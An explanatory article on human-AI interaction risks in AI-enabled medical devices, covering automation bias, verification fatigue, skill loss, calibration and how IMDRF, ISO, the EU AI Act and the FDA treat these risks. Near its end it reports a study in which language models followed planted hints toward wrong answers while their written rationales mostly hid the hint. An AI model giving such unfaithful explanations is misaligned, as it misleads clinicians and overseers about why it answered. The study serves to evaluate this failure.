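# Human-AI interaction risks in medical devices: misleading outputs, automation bias, verification fatigue and loss of clinical skill

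## How medical device risk is managed, and which AI risks regulators list

Human-AI interaction risks in medical devices are the ways patients can be harmed by how people use a device that contains artificial intelligence. A doctor may accept a wrong result, dismiss a right one, stop checking carefully, or after some years lose the ability to do the task alone. Any of this can happen even when the device performs exactly as its maker described. In April 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published a draft that lists these risks alongside more familiar ones such as poor training data and failed software integration.

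### What an AI-enabled medical device is

An AI-enabled medical device is a medical device that uses a trained model, in part or in whole, to achieve its medical purpose. IMDRF's April draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), distinguishes the device from the model inside it. The model is a mathematical construct that a training algorithm produces by learning from data, and it turns new input into a prediction. The device is the whole product, which may also include a screen, an alarm, a link to the hospital record and instructions for use. An engineer can measure a model's accuracy on old scans without involving a doctor, but that test doesn't show how often doctors who use the device reach the right answer.

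The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled medical devices by April 2026, 68% of them since 2022, according to BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine*. Radiology accounts for about three quarters of the total.

TriVerity is one device that advises clinicians. It is a blood test that the FDA authorised in 2025 for emergency patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to BioSpace, the test analyses RNA from genes that respond to infection, and an algorithm uses the pattern to distinguish a bacterial cause from a viral or non-infectious one. The result helps with triage, but a doctor still decides what to do with the patient.

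In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. The paper outlines a scale of autonomy, from devices that supply information, such as a health risk score, to devices that prescribe medication or start a clinical order set (a standard bundle of tests and treatments) on their own. The FDA would consider both a device's place on that scale and the harm that a wrong output could do.

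With an advisory device, much of the safety case depends on a clinician noticing wrong outputs before they affect the patient. If no clinician reviews the output, there is no reviewer to become careless, but skill loss remains a problem because somebody has to do the work when the device is switched off.

### The ISO 14971 chain

Manufacturers analyse medical device risks using ISO 14971, an international standard whose current edition dates from 2019. The IMDRF working group says AI-enabled devices follow the same basic framework as any other device.

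In an invented example, software in an emergency department checks head CT scans for bleeding and shows its result to the doctor on duty.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The result "no bleeding found" on a scan that does show a small bleed |
| Sequence of events | The steps that lead from the hazard to a person's exposure to it | At three in the morning the doctor glances at the scan, reads the result, agrees with it and signs the discharge letter |
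| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people to the hazard | The patient is at home with an untreated bleed, still taking a blood thinner |
| Harm | Injury or damage to health | The bleed grows and causes brain damage |
| Risk control | A measure that reduces the risk | A radiologist rereads every scan before the patient leaves |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after the controls | A few bleeds get past both readers |

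This standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Analysts often split the probability of harm into P1, the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2, the probability that the situation then leads to harm. The probability of harm is P1 × P2.

The clinician's check affects P1, as in this made-up example. Suppose the department scans 10,000 heads a year and 500 of them have a bleed. The model misses 5% of the bleeds, so it wrongly marks 25 scans as clear. If the doctors look at the scans themselves and catch 80% of those misses, 5 patients go home with an undetected bleed, and P1 is 5 in 10,000, or 0.0005. If 40% of such patients come to serious harm, P2 is 0.4. Multiplying P1 by P2 gives 0.0002, or 2 patients seriously harmed a year.

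After a year or two of using software that is nearly always right, the doctors in this example look less carefully and catch only 40% of its misses. Fifteen patients go home with a bleed, and 6 of them come to serious harm. The risk has tripled, although the model is as accurate as it was when the hospital bought it. A manufacturer who monitored only the model's accuracy would not detect the increase.

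The hospital could respond with the control in the table. If the radiologist catches two thirds of the 15, 5 patients are still missed and the residual risk is back to 2 serious injuries a year. But the radiologist also works through a long run of mostly correct AI results, and there is no obvious reason why the radiologist's catch rate should hold steady when the doctors' 80% did not.

ISO 14971 ranks controls for roughly this reason. A manufacturer should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures, and only then rely on information and training for users. The IMDRF working group wants manufacturers to ask even earlier, at the planning stage, whether the device needs an AI model at all or whether a rules-based approach would do, since for some medical uses the risks may exceed the clinical benefit. The group also thinks that choosing a suitable model at the start often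 works better than adding controls later to make up for a poor choice. The manufacturer then has to show that the clinical benefits outweigh any remaining risk.

### The four groups of risk in the IMDRF draft

Section 4.2 of the April draft (document N93) sorts AI-related risks into four groups: information; human-AI interaction; model training and data quality; and deployment, monitoring and performance after sale. The IMDRF working group presents the listed risks as starting points for a manufacturer's own analysis and does not claim the list is complete.

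The group on information begins from the "black box" problem, meaning that with some models people find it hard to understand how or why the model produced a given output. It has two entries:

- "Inaccurate or misleading outputs".
- "Incomplete information presentation", which includes giving no explanation of the probability of error.

In the CT example, "no bleeding found" is inaccurate if the scan has a bleed. A correct result is still incomplete if the screen doesn't show that the software misses one bleed in twenty, because the doctor then has no basis for deciding how hard to look.

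The group on human-AI interaction has six entries:

- Over-reliance or automation bias. The working group defines automation bias as the tendency of people making a decision to trust an automated system above what they themselves know or can do.
- Under-reliance or dismissal, where the clinician rejects or ignores advice that was right.
- Workflow disruption. A tool might, for example, add steps to a task or change who sees a result first.
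- Verification fatigue, which has no explanation in the list.
- Information overload, with alert fatigue as the example. Alert fatigue is a declining response to warnings because there are many of them and most need no action.
- De-learning of clinical knowledge, with the remark that over-reliance over time causes it.

The group on model training and data quality covers faults in a model's training data and mismatches between that data and the patients the model is later used on. Examples are wrong labels, under-represented patient groups and populations that change over the years. The group on deployment and post-market performance covers failures of installation, infrastructure and version control, including changes an outside company makes to a general-purpose model that the device depends on.

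In its section on human-AI interaction, the IMDRF working group also suggests that users may over-rely on a device because they perceive it as having human-like reasoning abilities and so give up some of their own independent reasoning. The group warns that human-AI interaction risks may develop gradually and "may not be detectible in testing or early use of a device".

If that second remark is right, a manufacturer could test in good faith, find no problem, and still sell a device with a serious one. In a usability study, a clinician typically uses a new device for a short session and knows that somebody is watching. Such a study can reveal a confusing screen, but it is unlikely to detect a decline in attention that sets in after a thousand correct results, and it cannot detect the loss of a skill over two years. The warning probably applies less to some of the six entries, such as workflow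 disruption, which should show up in the first week.

### What the list leaves open

Automation bias is the only one of the six interaction risks that section 4.2 defines. The section lists verification fatigue without explaining it. It gives a cause for de-learning but no definition, so it can't be used to decide whether a particular clinician has "de-learned" anything.

Verification fatigue can be defined as a decline in how carefully or how successfully a person checks AI outputs as the checking continues. The definition includes both because one can decline without the other. A doctor can spend as long on the two-hundredth scan as on the first and still catch fewer errors, or can speed up without missing more, so reading time alone is not a reliable measure of fatigue.

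Most research papers call de-learning "deskilling". The plainest name is "skill loss", meaning a decline in a clinician's ability to do a task without AI after a period of using it. The draft's phrase is narrower in two ways. It refers to clinical knowledge, but much of what a radiologist or an endoscopist might lose is visual skill, which a written exam would not measure. It also implies that the clinician had learned the skill in the first place. A trainee who has used the software from the first day may never acquire it, which researchers call never-skilling, and it is unclear whether the entry covers this.

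The list also includes no severities or probabilities, so strictly none of its entries is a risk in the ISO 14971 sense. The entries belong at different points in the chain. An inaccurate output is a hazard, while over-reliance is a step in the sequence of events, when the doctor accepts the output and signs the letter. Verification fatigue and de-learning are slow changes that come earlier and make such a step more likely. Copying all eight entries into the "hazard" column of a risk file would therefore do little to help a manufacturer understand how patients get hurt.

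The working group could hardly have put numbers in a general list, because the severity of a missed finding depends on the disease, and the probability depends on the model, the user and the ward. But this leaves each manufacturer to estimate how likely verification fatigue is without agreement on what to count.

A more awkward gap is that the draft does not say how much protection a manufacturer may credit to human oversight, even though over-reliance, verification fatigue and de-learning, all on its list, make people worse at overseeing. Section 4.3, directly after the list, calls human oversight essential throughout a device's life and says designers should consider whether users can interpret an output, override a recommendation and interrupt the automation. A later passage on general-purpose models, such as large language models, gives human oversight as an example of a risk control.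 The IMDRF working group does partly connect oversight with the listed risks, suggesting that human involvement in monitoring can help manufacturers stay aware of automation bias and adjust for it.

The working group describes every risk on its list as a key risk unique to AI-enabled devices, which seems overstated for the interaction risks. Bedside monitors and prescribing software caused alert fatigue long before they contained trained models, and people over-trusted automation in cockpits before they did so in clinics. This history is mostly helpful, because it means decades of older research are relevant to these risks.

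### What standing the draft has

Regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, along with the World Health Organization, set up the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) at a meeting in Ottawa in October 2011. It took over the work of the Global Harmonization Task Force and aims to bring national rules for medical devices closer together. Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are now members too, according to *IMDRF Publishes Report on Implementation of IMDRF Guidance* (Pugh and Loh, 2026).

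The working group responsible for N93 has one chair from the FDA and one from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled* page lists members from regulators and from companies such as GE Healthcare, Siemens Healthineers, Philips and Medtronic, but none from hospitals, medical societies or patient organisations. This may be partly why the entries about clinicians are so brief, though that is a guess.

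The group submitted its text in January 2026. At a session in Singapore in March, the IMDRF's Management Committee agreed to publish it for a 90-day public consultation, a decision that IMDRF's *Outcome Statement 29th Session of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum* (2026) records. The draft itself bears the date 7 April. The consultation page of IMDRF (2026) shows that comments opened on 11 April and closed on 11 July. (A news report by Eglovitch (2026), in *IMDRF drafts framework on best practices for using AI in medical devices*, gave 10 June as the deadline, which does not fit a 90-day period.)

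The IMDRF working group's document, N93, is not binding. Its statement of purpose says that it is not meant to serve as "regulation nor guidance", does not interpret any country's law, and does not imply a convergence of rules between countries. Individual jurisdictions may apply some or all of its concepts. Binding duties come from national and regional laws, and separate technical documents such as ISO/TS 24971-2 give more detailed advice on applying ISO 14971 to AI.

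In practice, the distinction between guidance and non-guidance is less clear than this suggests. Eglovitch calls the draft "the guidance" throughout, and the standing procedures of IMDRF (2025) use "IMDRF guidance" for the forum's documents in general. Under those procedures, each regulator decides for itself whether to adopt a final document, and may need at least a year to do so. According to a September 2026 report summarised by Pugh and Loh, at least three members had put each IMDRF guidance document but one into practice, and all members except China and Russia had fully adopted the forum's terms for reporting adverse events. So a manufacturer who ignored N93 would break no rule, but might reasonably expect an FDA or British reviewer to have read it.

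IMDRF does not appear to have published a final version as of early December 2026, so there is no revised list to compare with the April one. Under IMDRF's procedures, the Management Committee usually decides on final documents at its face-to-face sessions in March and September, and it can also send a text back to the working group or stop it. According to IMDRF's schedule, the first session after the consultation closed took place from 14 to 18 September. If the committee did not decide on N93 then, the next regular opportunity is March 2027, and the entries on verification fatigue and de-learning could still be defined, reworded or removed before that.

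## How standards and laws treat the same risks

N93 is not binding and may still change. Manufacturers who want firmer instructions on over-reliance or skill loss can turn to technical standards, European and American regulators, and a guide that academic researchers published in 2026. Most of these sources address over-reliance, few mention skill loss, and even fewer mention verification fatigue. The main binding text is the EU's AI Act, but its article on human oversight doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

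### The ISO specification and its forerunner

ISO 14971 covers every kind of medical device but gives no specific advice on trained models. In 2023 the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) published a companion guide to provide that advice. The American edition is AAMI TIR 34971. The British edition, BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence*, took effect on 31 May 2023.

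The BSI and AAMI committees behind the guide saw three differences between machine learning devices and older software that follows fixed rules. The newer devices learn from data, they can act with little or no clinician oversight, and even well-trained clinicians may be unable to follow the reasons for an output, which the committees called "inexplicability".

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then developed the guide into an international document, ISO/TS 24971-2. Voting on the final draft (ISO, 2026) ran from 26 February to 21 May. NSF, a testing and certification organisation, reports in its review *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) that the finished specification came out in June. Manufacturers read it clause by clause alongside ISO 14971. It adds no requirements to that standard, so manufacturers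 don't have to follow it.

For interaction risks, the most useful part is probably Annex B, a table with 15 rows. NSF considers this table the most practically valuable content in the document. Each row lists a hazard, a foreseeable sequence of events, the resulting hazardous situation, the harm and suggested controls. The topics include "overtrust", data quality and overfitting (a model that fits its training data too closely to work well on new patients). NSF's list of the table's topics does not include fatigue or skill loss.

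Overtrust means trusting a device more than its performance justifies. Like over-reliance, it is a step in the sequence of events and not strictly a hazard. The table's layout helps show this, because a manufacturer who completes the whole row must record which output the doctor trusted, what the doctor then did, and how the patient was harmed.

Annex C lists questions that help a manufacturer find the features of a device that affect safety. It is about nine pages long in the final draft, and NSF reports that its drafters explicitly do not want manufacturers to use it as a checklist. Annex D has a six-level scale of autonomy, from Level 0, "Manual Support", to Level 5, full autonomy with continuous learning. The 2023 guide had instead adapted IMDRF's older categories for medical software. The middle levels of such a scale are likely to be the difficult ones for the risks in N93, because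 the software does much of the work but the clinician still has to catch its mistakes.

ISO also recommends that the risk management team include someone who knows the clinical workflow and someone trained in usability engineering, the discipline of designing products so that people use them safely. The usability engineer should also understand how transparency and explainability affect use. This is sensible, because a team of software engineers could easily leave both people out. *Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024), written by specialists from Siemens Healthcare, Philips, Stryker and two smaller German organisations, is a step-by-step guide to applying the existing usability standard, IEC 62366-1, to AI devices.

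ISO's final draft defines twelve terms, including "training data", "overfitting" and "transparency", but none describes how people rely on a device, which suggests that such reliance is not the draft's main focus. It defines "bias" as a systematic difference in how a system treats some people or things compared with others. Annex A explains this sense at length, so a reader looking for automation bias may well turn to that annex by mistake.

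NSF's main criticism is that the specification identifies what manufacturers should worry about, but rarely how much they should worry or how to measure it. For example, it mentions the number of patients a test needs, the reliability of expert labels in training data, and the amount of change in a model's performance that should trigger action, but does not develop any of these topics. NSF accepts that this is arguably appropriate for a document of its type, but warns that a risk file that cites the specification at every clause might still not withstand serious scrutiny.

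NSF's examples concern data and models, but the problem seems worse for overtrust. A manufacturer can find a method for choosing a sample size in a statistics textbook, whereas measures of overtrust mostly come from research papers, and the manufacturer has to choose one and defend the choice to a regulator.

### The exclusion of large language models

ISO/TS 24971-2 does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. NSF calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky", because such models fit the specification's own definition of a machine learning model. The exclusion is also hard to apply to a language model that can only choose one answer from a fixed list, because it behaves much like an ordinary classifier. Manufacturers of such devices have to decide for themselves whether the specification applies and justify the decision in the risk file.

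The exclusion leaves out devices whose outputs are particularly hard to check. The CT software described earlier gives one of two answers, which the doctor can compare with the scan. A language model, however, might read three days of notes and draft a discharge letter without mentioning that a colleague stopped the patient's blood thinner. Because the letter reads well, the doctor can find the omission only by rereading the notes, which the software was meant to make unnecessary. The meaning of an error rate is also less clear here, since a letter can be wrong in many ways, most of which don't matter.

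N93, from the IMDRF working group, has a wider scope and discusses general-purpose models such as large language models. Its remark about users who perceive human-like reasoning in a device applies much more to a chatbot than to a bleed detector. But N93 is a draft, and the FDA was still asking for comments on generative devices in August 2026. A manufacturer of the discharge letter software therefore has less settled guidance than a manufacturer of the CT software, though users of the letter software probably have more trouble checking its output.

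NSF thinks most machine learning devices now on the market fit the ISO specification. The specification works best for models with a limited set of possible outputs and a correct answer to test against.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between "providers", usually the manufacturers, and "deployers", such as hospitals and clinics. Chakraborty and Setty (2026), in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, distinguish deployers from "users" under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The user is the person who operates the device, while the deployer can be the whole organisation.

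Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, covers only high-risk systems. Under joint guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board (MDCG, 2025), AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. This includes all devices in MDR classes IIa, IIb and III, but excludes most devices in the lowest class. Software that a hospital builds for its own use under the in-house exemption is not high-risk by this route either, although its doctors could over-rely on it just as easily.

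For a high-risk device, the manufacturer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The manufacturer can build oversight measures into the device, identify measures for the hospital to put in place, or both. Under the text in force since July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" that people may come to follow the output automatically or trust it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

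The article's point about automation bias is weaker than it may appear because it concerns only awareness. A doctor can be aware of automation bias and still accept a wrong result when tired on a night shift. A manufacturer could plausibly argue that an on-screen warning and a page in the training manual are enough. A regulator could reply that the same article requires "effective" oversight and gives its aim as preventing or minimising risks to health. But the article sets no threshold for how often users may accept wrong outputs, and without one it is hard to see how a regulator would prove a breach.

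*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, raises a similar concern about enforcing the awareness requirement. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The point about context seems right, since a manufacturer can improve the screen but the hospital decides how many scans a doctor reads in a night.

The same article of the EU law is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article does not require two people to confirm what an AI system finds on a CT scan.

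Article 26 also requires hospitals to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A broader duty on "AI literacy" already applies to both manufacturers and hospitals, but the EU softened it in July 2026. They previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) clarifies that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

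### How the AI Act fits with the device rules

MDCG describes the AI Act and the MDR as complementary. The MDR already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors, taking into account what users know and whether they need training, but it does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, which the AI Act does. Manufacturers must comply with both, but can use one set of technical documents and one risk management system.

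MDCG also confirms that human oversight can count as a risk control, with the same order of priority as in ISO 14971. But more oversight is not always safer. For example, MDCG says a highly autonomous surgical device should not let a human intervene at a critical point in the operation if that would leave the patient at risk.

Article 14 and MDCG's answers on oversight, like N93, give no method for deciding how much protection a manufacturer may attribute to the human overseer. MDCG's document isn't binding and predates the 2026 amendments.

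### When the EU rules start to apply

The original AI Act would have applied its high-risk rules to medical devices from August 2027. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed taking medical devices out of most of the Act. The Council and the European Parliament rejected this in a deal on 7 May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* page. Team-NB, the association of European notified bodies, thinks the proposal would have made little practical difference to developers, since the same requirements would have moved into the device regulations.

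The deal became law as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which has been in force since 27 July 2026. Article 14 and the other high-risk rules will now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

Many devices will be exempt even then. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before that date, it can keep selling more without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may include devices for some public hospitals. The exemption is a reasonable way to avoid sudden withdrawals from the market, but it is poorly suited to slow risks. The exempt devices are the ones that clinicians will have used for longest, so any loss of skill or decline in checking will have had the most time to develop.

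The Commission could also narrow the AI Act's requirements for medical devices before they apply. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt legislation specifying where manufacturers can follow the device rules instead of parts of the AI Act. It can allow this only where the device rules protect people at least as well. The legislation could affect Article 14, but MDCG's reading of the MDR suggests that equivalent protection against automation bias would be hard to show. The Commission cannot limit the hospital's duties under Article 26 in this way.

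The EU is also revising the MDR, and in May the law firm Taylor Wessing expected that revision to become the main forum for settling the overlap. On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's public health committee adopted its position. According to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both laws and have the Commission propose rules tailored to AI devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, which could matter a good deal for hospital software. None of this is law yet, and a manufacturer planning a device for 2029 can't be sure that Article 14 will apply in its current form.

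### The FDA's guidance

The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It was still a draft in February 2026, when Henry and Forton, human factors specialists at the consultancy Emergo by UL, summarised it in *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions* (2026). FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers even when final, but departing from it carries some risk because the FDA also decides whether they can sell the device.

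The FDA's draft contains more about testing than the European texts. The FDA treats the clinician and the software as a "human-AI team" and wants manufacturers to examine the team's performance. For a tool that predicts sepsis, a manufacturer should check that clinicians understand what triggered an alert and how confident the software is in it. In some cases, the manufacturer may also need to compare the team with people using a similar device without AI. This test is demanding because even a very accurate model could fail it if doctors dismissed its correct warnings or accepted its wrong ones.

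The FDA also expects the risk analysis to cover automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance, as well as information that is missing, unclear or easy to misunderstand. Henry and Forton suggest that manufacturers will have to consider new controls in response, such as displaying a confidence level and requiring the user to check the AI's work when confidence falls below a set threshold. This would direct attention to doubtful cases but would not address errors the model makes with high confidence.

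The agency's guidance on clinical decision support covers whether advisory software counts as a medical device in the first place. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a US law of 2016, some software that advises health professionals falls outside the device rules. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exclusion, so the CT tool would be a device even if professionals could review the basis for its recommendations.

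In the September 2022 edition of this guidance, the FDA used automation bias to decide which software falls under the device rules. The agency argued that people are more likely to over-rely on software when it gives them a single answer or when they must act too quickly to weigh other information, so software for time-critical decisions should remain under those rules. The January 2026 edition, which replaced it, is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The law still exempts software only if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations, which they can hardly do when they have two minutes to act.

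If software does not count as a medical device, its manufacturer doesn't have to submit it to the FDA, so no FDA reviewer will ask how often clinicians follow its incorrect advice.

### The guide by Mathias and colleagues

Rebecca Mathias and six colleagues from Dresden, Oxford and Geneva published *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* in the journal NEJM AI in 2026. They reviewed usability and safety standards, regulatory guidelines and research on AI in healthcare, and also consulted clinicians, regulatory experts and human factors specialists. They concluded that existing approval requirements only partly address many of the risks that arise when people use these devices. The university's summary, TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026), describes seven:

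- Users misunderstand or misinterpret outputs, partly because the system is opaque.
- Users trust the system too much or too little.
- Automation bias leads users to adopt recommendations uncritically.
- Clinicians lose skills.
- The technology causes its users stress ("technostress").
- Clinicians gradually start using the device for purposes beyond the intended ones ("indication creep").
- Users make errors because the system has changed or has several operating modes.

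Four of these seven risks correspond closely to entries in N93. N93's group of interaction risks does not include technostress or indication creep, and indication creep looks like a serious omission. For example, a hospital that buys software to find large bleeds may slowly come to treat it as a test for all bleeds without anyone deciding to do so. The seven risks do not include verification fatigue or alert fatigue, unless technostress includes them.

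Mathias and colleagues make seven recommendations to manufacturers and the people who evaluate devices. Manufacturers should define who will use the device, in what setting, and which tasks belong to the human and which to the system. They should present results clearly, fit the device into existing workflows, train users where necessary and provide a safe fallback if the system fails. After sale, they should watch for misuse and over-reliance, correct both, and tell users about changes so that hospitals can adjust their working practices.

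If the fallback for a system failure is that doctors will read the scans themselves, skill loss weakens that plan, and the manufacturer would need some evidence that the doctors can still read scans well enough. The guide is general by design and has not yet been tried on particular devices. According to TU Dresden, pilot applications are the next step.

### Which document names which risk

| Document | Risks to or from users that it names | Binding? |
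|---|---|---|
| IMDRF N93 (draft, April 2026) | Misleading or incomplete information; over-reliance and automation bias; under-reliance; workflow disruption; verification fatigue; information overload; de-learning | No |
| AAMI TIR 34971 (2023) | Inexplicability; reduced clinician oversight | No |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 (June 2026) | Overtrust; the black-box problem | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Automation bias, including over-reliance | Yes, for high-risk medical devices from 2 August 2028, with exemptions for older ones |
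| MDCG guidance (June 2025) | Use errors | No, but the laws it explains are binding |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled device software (January 2025) | Automation bias; over-reliance; under-reliance; missing, unclear or misunderstood information | No |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support (September 2022 edition, replaced January 2026) | Automation bias, especially in time-critical decisions | No, but the law it interprets is binding |
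| Mathias and colleagues (2026) | Misinterpretation; too much or too little trust; automation bias; deskilling; technostress; indication creep; errors from system changes or modes | No |

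## How AI outputs mislead when their reasoning and error rate are hidden

An AI output can mislead a doctor because the screen usually shows much less than the model computed. Experiments with clinicians only partly support the usual proposal of adding an explanation, and some explanations made wrong outputs more convincing.

### From score to decision

The model in the CT example computes a score, say between 0 and 1. The manufacturer picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the software displays "bleeding suspected" for scores at or above it and "no bleeding found" for the rest. The doctor reads those words and acts on them.

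| Step | In the CT example | What the doctor can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.47 | Which features of the scan produced the score |
| Threshold | 0.5, so the scan counts as clear | That the score was close to the threshold |
| Label | "No bleeding found" | How often this label is wrong |
| Reading | The doctor takes it to mean "no bleed" | Which kinds of bleed the software can detect |

A scan that scores 0.47 and a scan that scores 0.02 produce the same words on screen if both fall below the threshold for flagging a bleed. Setting the threshold also involves judging which error is worse, since a lower threshold catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms. A doctor who doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether the manufacturer was more willing to risk missed bleeds or false alarms.

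IMDRF's working group uses a thermometer to illustrate the different forms an output can take. The same model could report a temperature in degrees, one of three categories ("subnormal", "normal" or "fever"), or simply "positive" or "negative" for fever. A nurse who sees 37.9 might measure again in an hour, but would probably not do so after seeing "negative". *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a paper on lung cancer treatment, similarly notes that a yes/no classifier labels every patient, including those whose evidence is ambiguous.

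### Calibration

Showing the score helps only if the model is calibrated, which means that each probability it gives matches how often the finding is actually present. If the CT software gives 200 scans an 80% probability of a bleed, about 160 of them should show one. If only 90 do, the model is overconfident.

Calibration is separate from the ability to rank patients. Researchers often measure ranking by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the finding higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Halving all of a well-calibrated model's scores would leave the AUC the same but make every probability wrong by a factor of two. A manufacturer can therefore report a high AUC for a device whose percentages are badly misleading.

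The IMDRF draft lists poor calibration as a risk when a hospital uses a device outside the setting where the manufacturer validated it. But none of the draft's examples of common evaluation metrics measures calibration alone. The closest is mean squared error, which also depends on how well the device ranks cases.

Doctors may recognise an absurd result for one patient, but they cannot tell from single cases that a model's probabilities have drifted. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a sepsis model already in hospital use that had an AUC of only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it (guessing would give 0.5). According to Sánchez, routine use had not revealed the decline in the model's calibration.

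### What a bare "positive" means

Suppose 1% of patients have a finding, and a device has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the finding whom the device flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the device leaves unflagged. For 1,000 patients the results are:

| | Have the finding | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
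| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 flagged patients have the finding, so a bare "positive" is right about 8% of the time. This figure is the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With these numbers it is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 0.083. A "negative" is right 891 times out of 892.

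The manufacturer could truthfully call this device 90% accurate, since 900 of its 1,000 results are correct. A doctor might reasonably, but wrongly, take that to mean that a flagged patient has a 90% chance of having the finding. (Software that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate.)

The PPV also depends on where the hospital uses the device. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the finding, the same device would flag 260 patients in 1,000, of whom 180 have it, so a "positive" would be right 69% of the time. A doctor who works in both settings sees the same "positive" despite this difference. Displaying a probability instead doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model calibrated on the specialist clinic's patients will probably overstate the risk in a general population.

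### Explainability and interpretability

A doctor using a black-box model can't find out why it flagged a particular patient. The error rate only measures how often the model's outputs are wrong.

IMDRF's working group distinguishes explainability from interpretability, using definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Explainability concerns how a system works, while interpretability concerns what its output means given the device's purpose. In the CT example, "a bright patch near the left temple raised the score" is an explanation, and "the software found no bleed, but it misses one bleed in twenty" helps with interpretation. A doctor could easily have either without the other.

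The working group then blurs its own distinction by restating interpretability as users' ability to understand how a device arrives at its outputs, which sounds like explainability again. Many computer scientists instead use "interpretable" to mean that a model is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. A manufacturer who promises an "interpretable" device should probably say which meaning it intends.

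### Heat maps and written rationales

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. The common version, a saliency map, shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, point out that such a map shows which area affected the output but not which feature in that area did. A bright area over the lower left lung could mean that the model detected signs of pneumonia, or that it has learned to respond to a chest drain. The paper also cites research showing that many saliency methods produce maps that do not depend on the underlying model, which is a serious defect in an explanation.

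*Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a 2026 review of AI in orthopaedics, gives the example of hip fractures, where the map may look convincing while the model's result depends on things that merely tend to accompany a fracture.

Language models can explain their answers in words, which makes it harder to notice that their actual reasoning is hidden. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a knowledgeable reader, and faithful if it reflects what actually determined the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested the faithfulness of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions styled after the US medical licensing exam. The models answered 86% to 92% of them correctly. The researchers then blanked out the part of the question that matched one step of the model's stated reasoning, and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the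 answer.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because an honest doctor who diagnosed pneumonia from five signs would still diagnose it from four. The team's other main test is more convincing. They added a hint that named a wrong answer, and the models chose that answer in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A doctor who read the explanations that left out the hint would have seen clinical reasons for an answer that came largely from the hint. Newer models have replaced all three, but a hospital would need to repeat the test before assuming the problem is gone.

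*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports the related result that, on 150 exam questions, correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. Redundant clues may partly explain this too, since easy questions tend to contain more of them. Either way, a doctor can't use the faithfulness of a rationale as a sign that the answer is right.

### The 2023 trial of biased AI

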